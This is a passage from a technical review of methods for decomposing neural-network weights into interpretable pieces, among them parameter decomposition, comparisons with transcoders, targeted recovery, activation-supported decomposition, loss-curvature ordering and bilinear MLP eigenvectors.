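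| Important pieces, with random masks on the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Robustness is also limited. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination of supposedly unimportant components, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83. It rose to 3.84 with 80 steps and 40.2 with 320, so some combinations still severely disrupt the output.

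The choice of test can change which pieces appear to matter. For example, after "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues found a circuit of 14 pieces that predicts ">" when all other pieces are off, but it fails once the optimiser can switch other pieces partly back on. Removing one group of attention pieces from the original model cuts the probability to 0.015, but the same removal has almost no effect in a pruned circuit whose unimportant pieces are off.

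### Comparison with transcoders

A transcoder is a wider network trained to imitate an MLP with only a few units active at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs with either transcoders or their own pieces. With each method's usual training, their pieces raised the loss less than transcoders did at the same number of active parts.

The pieces are usually trained on the model's final output, while transcoders are usually trained to match each layer, which gives the pieces an advantage. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the final output too, the pieces lost their clear lead. The best transcoders raised the loss by 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for the pieces. But those transcoders had been trained on the original model's activations, and they raised the loss by about 2.9 to 3.5 when given activations that included the errors of earlier replacements. The pieces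 stayed within 0.32 to 0.42 in both settings.

Transcoders also tend to split one feature into several narrower ones as they get larger. The number of pieces the decomposition used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the number available was halved or quadrupled, which is good evidence that it doesn't split pieces in the same way. This range comes from a stricter count than the earlier figure.

A second test is less convincing. It measures the share of parts in a small decomposition that have several close matches (a cosine above 0.5 between write vectors) in a large one. The share was 57% for transcoders and 2.7% for the pieces. However, two runs of the parameter decomposition that differ only in their random starting values have an average best match of just 0.48. Many pieces may therefore have no close match, which would keep the 2.7% figure low whether or not pieces split.

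### Pieces that span attention heads

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the query matrices of all six heads in a layer as one matrix, and did the same for the key, value and output matrices, so a single piece can act in several heads. In the layer they studied most closely, one query piece and one key piece are important on nearly every token. Together they raise attention to recent tokens, most strongly in one head but also in others. Removing the query piece greatly reduced this attention in every head that showed it, while removing any other query piece had no distinguishable effect.

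Another query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It interacts with two key pieces, one for "it" and one for "there", "here" and "it", mainly in one head and less strongly in a second. This helps the model recognise phrases such as "there is" and "it seems", but only crudely, because a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

Separate SVDs of each head's QK matrix would divide such behaviour among the heads. The removal experiment is much better evidence that several heads share a mechanism than nonzero weights alone, because every piece of a joined matrix can have some weight in every head.

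### An edit by hand

In the third layer's MLP output matrix, Bushnaq and colleagues found a component that responds to the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its write vector with a multiple of the unembedding vector for "o" to make the model complete emoticons as surprised faces (":o"). The edit raised the probability of "o" after the first character of emoticons.

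With only ten training examples, low-rank adaptation disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit but disturbed text in general more. With 947 examples, it did better on both. Bushnaq and colleagues chose this task because the model seemed to have a few components that dealt only with emoticons, so most edits would probably be harder.

### Cost and repeatability

SVD of these 24 matrices takes seconds on an ordinary computer. The parameter decomposition took 400,000 training steps and about 13 billion tokens of text. Based on its published dimensions, the network that estimates importance has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model being decomposed. The decomposition's results also depend on the text used and on several settings that need tuning.

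SVD returns the same components every time, apart from signs and ties. Two runs of the parameter decomposition do not. Matching each piece in one run with the most similar piece in another gave these average cosines:

| | Trained pieces | Untrained pieces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write vectors | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Read vectors | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Whole rank-one pieces | 0.28 | 0.01 |

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, point out that some of this variation is harmless. A rank-two mechanism needs two rank-one pieces, but many different pairs add up to the same mechanism. SVD has the same ambiguity when two singular values are equal. Other differences may come from incomplete training, or from query and key pieces that have changed together and still match each other.

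SVD's orthogonality requirement can make it return the same wrong split every time, so repeatability alone is not enough reason to prefer it. In the 120-degree example, SVD is not even unique, but requiring one component per active feature identifies the three columns.

The parameter decomposition also depends less than SVD on the arbitrary coordinates inside an attention head. If an invertible matrix A changes those coordinates, a piece uvᵀ of W_V becomes (Au)vᵀ, a piece u′v′ᵀ of W_O becomes u′(v′ᵀA⁻¹), and the masked model gives the same output. Only secondary parts of the training, such as the penalty on Δ, depend on the choice of A.

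### Explaining only chosen inputs

To reduce computation, Vigouroux and Sharkey look only for the pieces that a model needs on selected texts. Training alternates between those texts and general text. On the selected texts, a few rank-one pieces must reproduce the output even when the remainder Δ is partly or fully switched off. On general text, Δ stays on and handles everything that the model does not need on the selected texts. The general text matters because activations on a narrow set of inputs cover few directions, so training on those inputs alone would not constrain a piece's effect along the other directions.

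When applied to CSS, the code that styles web pages, the method found 1,638 pieces in the same four-layer model and used about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition. A model with only those pieces stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6, but the divergence was 2 or more on every other language tested.

Vigouroux and Sharkey also studied a 12-layer model with two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers normally complete with "np" and "pd". They found 248 pieces. Removing the pieces specific to one line erased its completion and had almost no effect on other text. They then rescaled and swapped the write vectors within each of two pairs of pieces. After the swap, the model completed each line with the other's abbreviation, and its predictions on most other text hardly changed. This is stronger evidence for the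 read and write vectors than the removal result, because training never optimised for the swap.

The pieces can still be coarser than those of a full decomposition. In the four-layer model, the two Python lines gave 77 targeted pieces, while the full decomposition used 1,708 on the same inputs. If two mechanisms are always active together in the selected texts, the method can merge them into one piece.

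As with learned masks, the chosen pieces may leave out a backup, which the targeted method then leaves hidden in Δ. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy network to copy a number in two separate ways, and the decomposition missed many of the redundant pieces. They found preliminary signs of the same problem with CSS. Someone who wants to erase a fact would have to find every copy of it.

### Tying pieces to activation features

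A matrix has many possible decompositions, and its weights do not show which one the model uses. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) addresses this with activation-supported parameter decomposition, which learns features of the activations and pieces of the weights together. Each piece belongs to one feature and is on only when that feature is active. Training requires the features to rebuild the activations and the active pieces to rebuild the matrix's own output, so the training signal at the matrix does not have to pass through all the later layers.

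The comparison used one matrix from each of three models. A language model was given four texts that activated one component and one text that activated another, and had to pick the odd one out. The table gives its accuracy. Random guessing would score 0.20.

| Matrix | Activation-supported | Transcoder | Adversarial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small, W_in | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-2-2B, W_out | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
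| Qwen-3-8B, W_O | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 |

The adversarial method's scores may partly reflect its settings. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend using no more than about twice as many pieces as the matrix needs, while Cao and colleagues used 36,864 pieces per matrix for the two larger models.

Cao and colleagues also removed the pieces that most affected a chosen feature in Qwen. The resulting change was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as the change from removing random pieces. For the adversarial method, the ratio was 0.9, slightly worse than random.

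These gains come with weaker requirements, since the pieces do not have to add up to W and training does not test whether the unused ones can be removed in any combination. Cao and colleagues left out both conditions because including them had mixed or negative effects in trials. The method would therefore allow the separate copies for dogs and cats. A piece can describe well what a matrix does on certain texts without being a separable part of the matrix.

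Cao and colleagues then decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 pieces and looked for the indirect object identification circuit. They found a piece for repeated names in head 3.0 and one related to induction in head 5.5, both among the strongest inputs to S-inhibition head 8.6. Removing one query piece and one key piece from head 8.6 largely suppressed its attention to the repeated name. The decomposition is also limited here, since one piece in head 5.5 represents "token following a name" in general and not the particular name.

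### Ordering pieces by curvature

Another way to get more pieces than the rank is to combine two sets of directions that come from data. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, collect the inputs x to an MLP matrix and the gradients g of the loss at its output. From these they compute the activation covariance C and the corresponding matrix G for the gradients. If v₁, v₂ and so on are the eigenvectors of C, and u₁, u₂ and so on are those of G, then

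W = Σᵢⱼ (uᵢᵀWvⱼ) uᵢvⱼᵀ.

The sum has one piece for every pairing of a u with a v, so a 1,024 by 4,096 matrix gives about 4.2 million pieces, compared with at most 1,024 singular components. Many pieces share a read or write vector, but different read vectors are orthogonal to each other, and so are different write vectors. The method therefore allows more than 1,024 pieces, but it doesn't allow for features whose directions are 120 degrees apart.

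The pieces come in order of curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends when a weight changes. Adding a small amount ε of uᵢvⱼᵀ to W changes the loss on one token by roughly ε(vⱼᵀx)(uᵢᵀg). If activations and gradients are independent, the average square of this change is

ε²μⱼλᵢ,

where μⱼ and λᵢ are the eigenvalues that belong to vⱼ and uᵢ. The product μⱼλᵢ approximates the curvature. It does not depend on how much of uᵢvⱼᵀ the matrix contains, so a piece can rank high and still be almost absent from W.

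Earlier work linked memorised examples to high curvature of the loss, but Merullo and colleagues expect memorisation to be linked to low curvature when it is averaged over many examples. Each memorised text needs its own weight directions, so its sharp curvature nearly disappears in the average. Mechanisms that many texts share produce moderate curvature on all of them, so they have the highest average curvature.

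They tested this on OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data, using texts it could recite exactly. They compared how strongly memorised and ordinary texts lay along different groups of input directions. At layer 22, the half with the lowest curvature responded 23.1% more strongly to memorised text, while the tenth with the highest curvature responded 26% more strongly to ordinary text. Singular vectors separated the two kinds of text in some layers, but not in this consistent order. In the last layer of an image classifier trained with some random labels, the top tenth responded more than twice as strongly to images with correct labels as to memorised ones, a pattern that SVD did not show.

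This comparison used only the input directions, not the individual pairs used in the edits. Removing low-curvature pieces suppressed recitation of untargeted texts far better than BalancedSubnet did, and raised perplexity less. BalancedSubnet also needs examples of what to remove. Arithmetic and recall of facts got worse, while logical reasoning and answering from a supplied text held up. LASER, by contrast, improved factual answers by removing small singular components, so low curvature and small singular values evidently do not select the same parts of a model.

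### Layers without a separate nonlinear function

None of these methods gives a decomposition of a whole MLP that remains exact through its nonlinear function. That becomes possible if the MLP is bilinear, which means that it multiplies the outputs of two linear maps and applies no other nonlinear function:

MLP(x) = W_down (W_gate x ⊙ W_up x).

This is a gated MLP without the function g. Choose any output direction d, such as a token's unembedding vector. Let aₖ and bₖ be the k-th rows of W_gate and W_up, written as columns, and let cₖ be the dot product of d with the k-th column of W_down. The amount that the layer writes along d is then xᵀBx, where

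B = ½ Σₖ cₖ(aₖbₖᵀ + bₖaₖᵀ).

B is symmetric, so it has orthogonal eigenvectors q₁, q₂ and so on, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and

d · MLP(x) = λ₁(q₁ᵀx)² + λ₂(q₂ᵀx)² + …

The equation is exact for every input and requires no text data. Each eigenvector contributes separately to the output, and the contributions add together even though the layer is nonlinear.

Eigenvectors can still mix features. Suppose a layer multiplies two features, x₁ and x₂, so that it responds only when both are present. The eigenvectors are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), with eigenvalues of 0.5 and −0.5.

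| Input | First eigenvector's contribution | Second eigenvector's contribution | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both features at 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only one feature at 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |

The first eigenvector also responds when only one feature is present, and the second cancels that response. Removing the second would therefore make the layer respond to either feature alone. As with the sum and difference in SVD, neither vector is one of the original features.

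Each output direction has at most as many eigenvectors as there are input dimensions. But eigenvectors for different output directions can overlap, so SVD's limit does not apply to the layer as a whole. The analyst still has to choose which output directions to study. Because each eigenvector's response is squared, it is the same for an input and its opposite, unless the input includes a constant that can distinguish them.

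The equation does not hold for Llama or Gemma, because their gates apply a further nonlinear function. Using it requires training a model with bilinear layers, or replacing an existing model's MLPs with such layers and retraining it.
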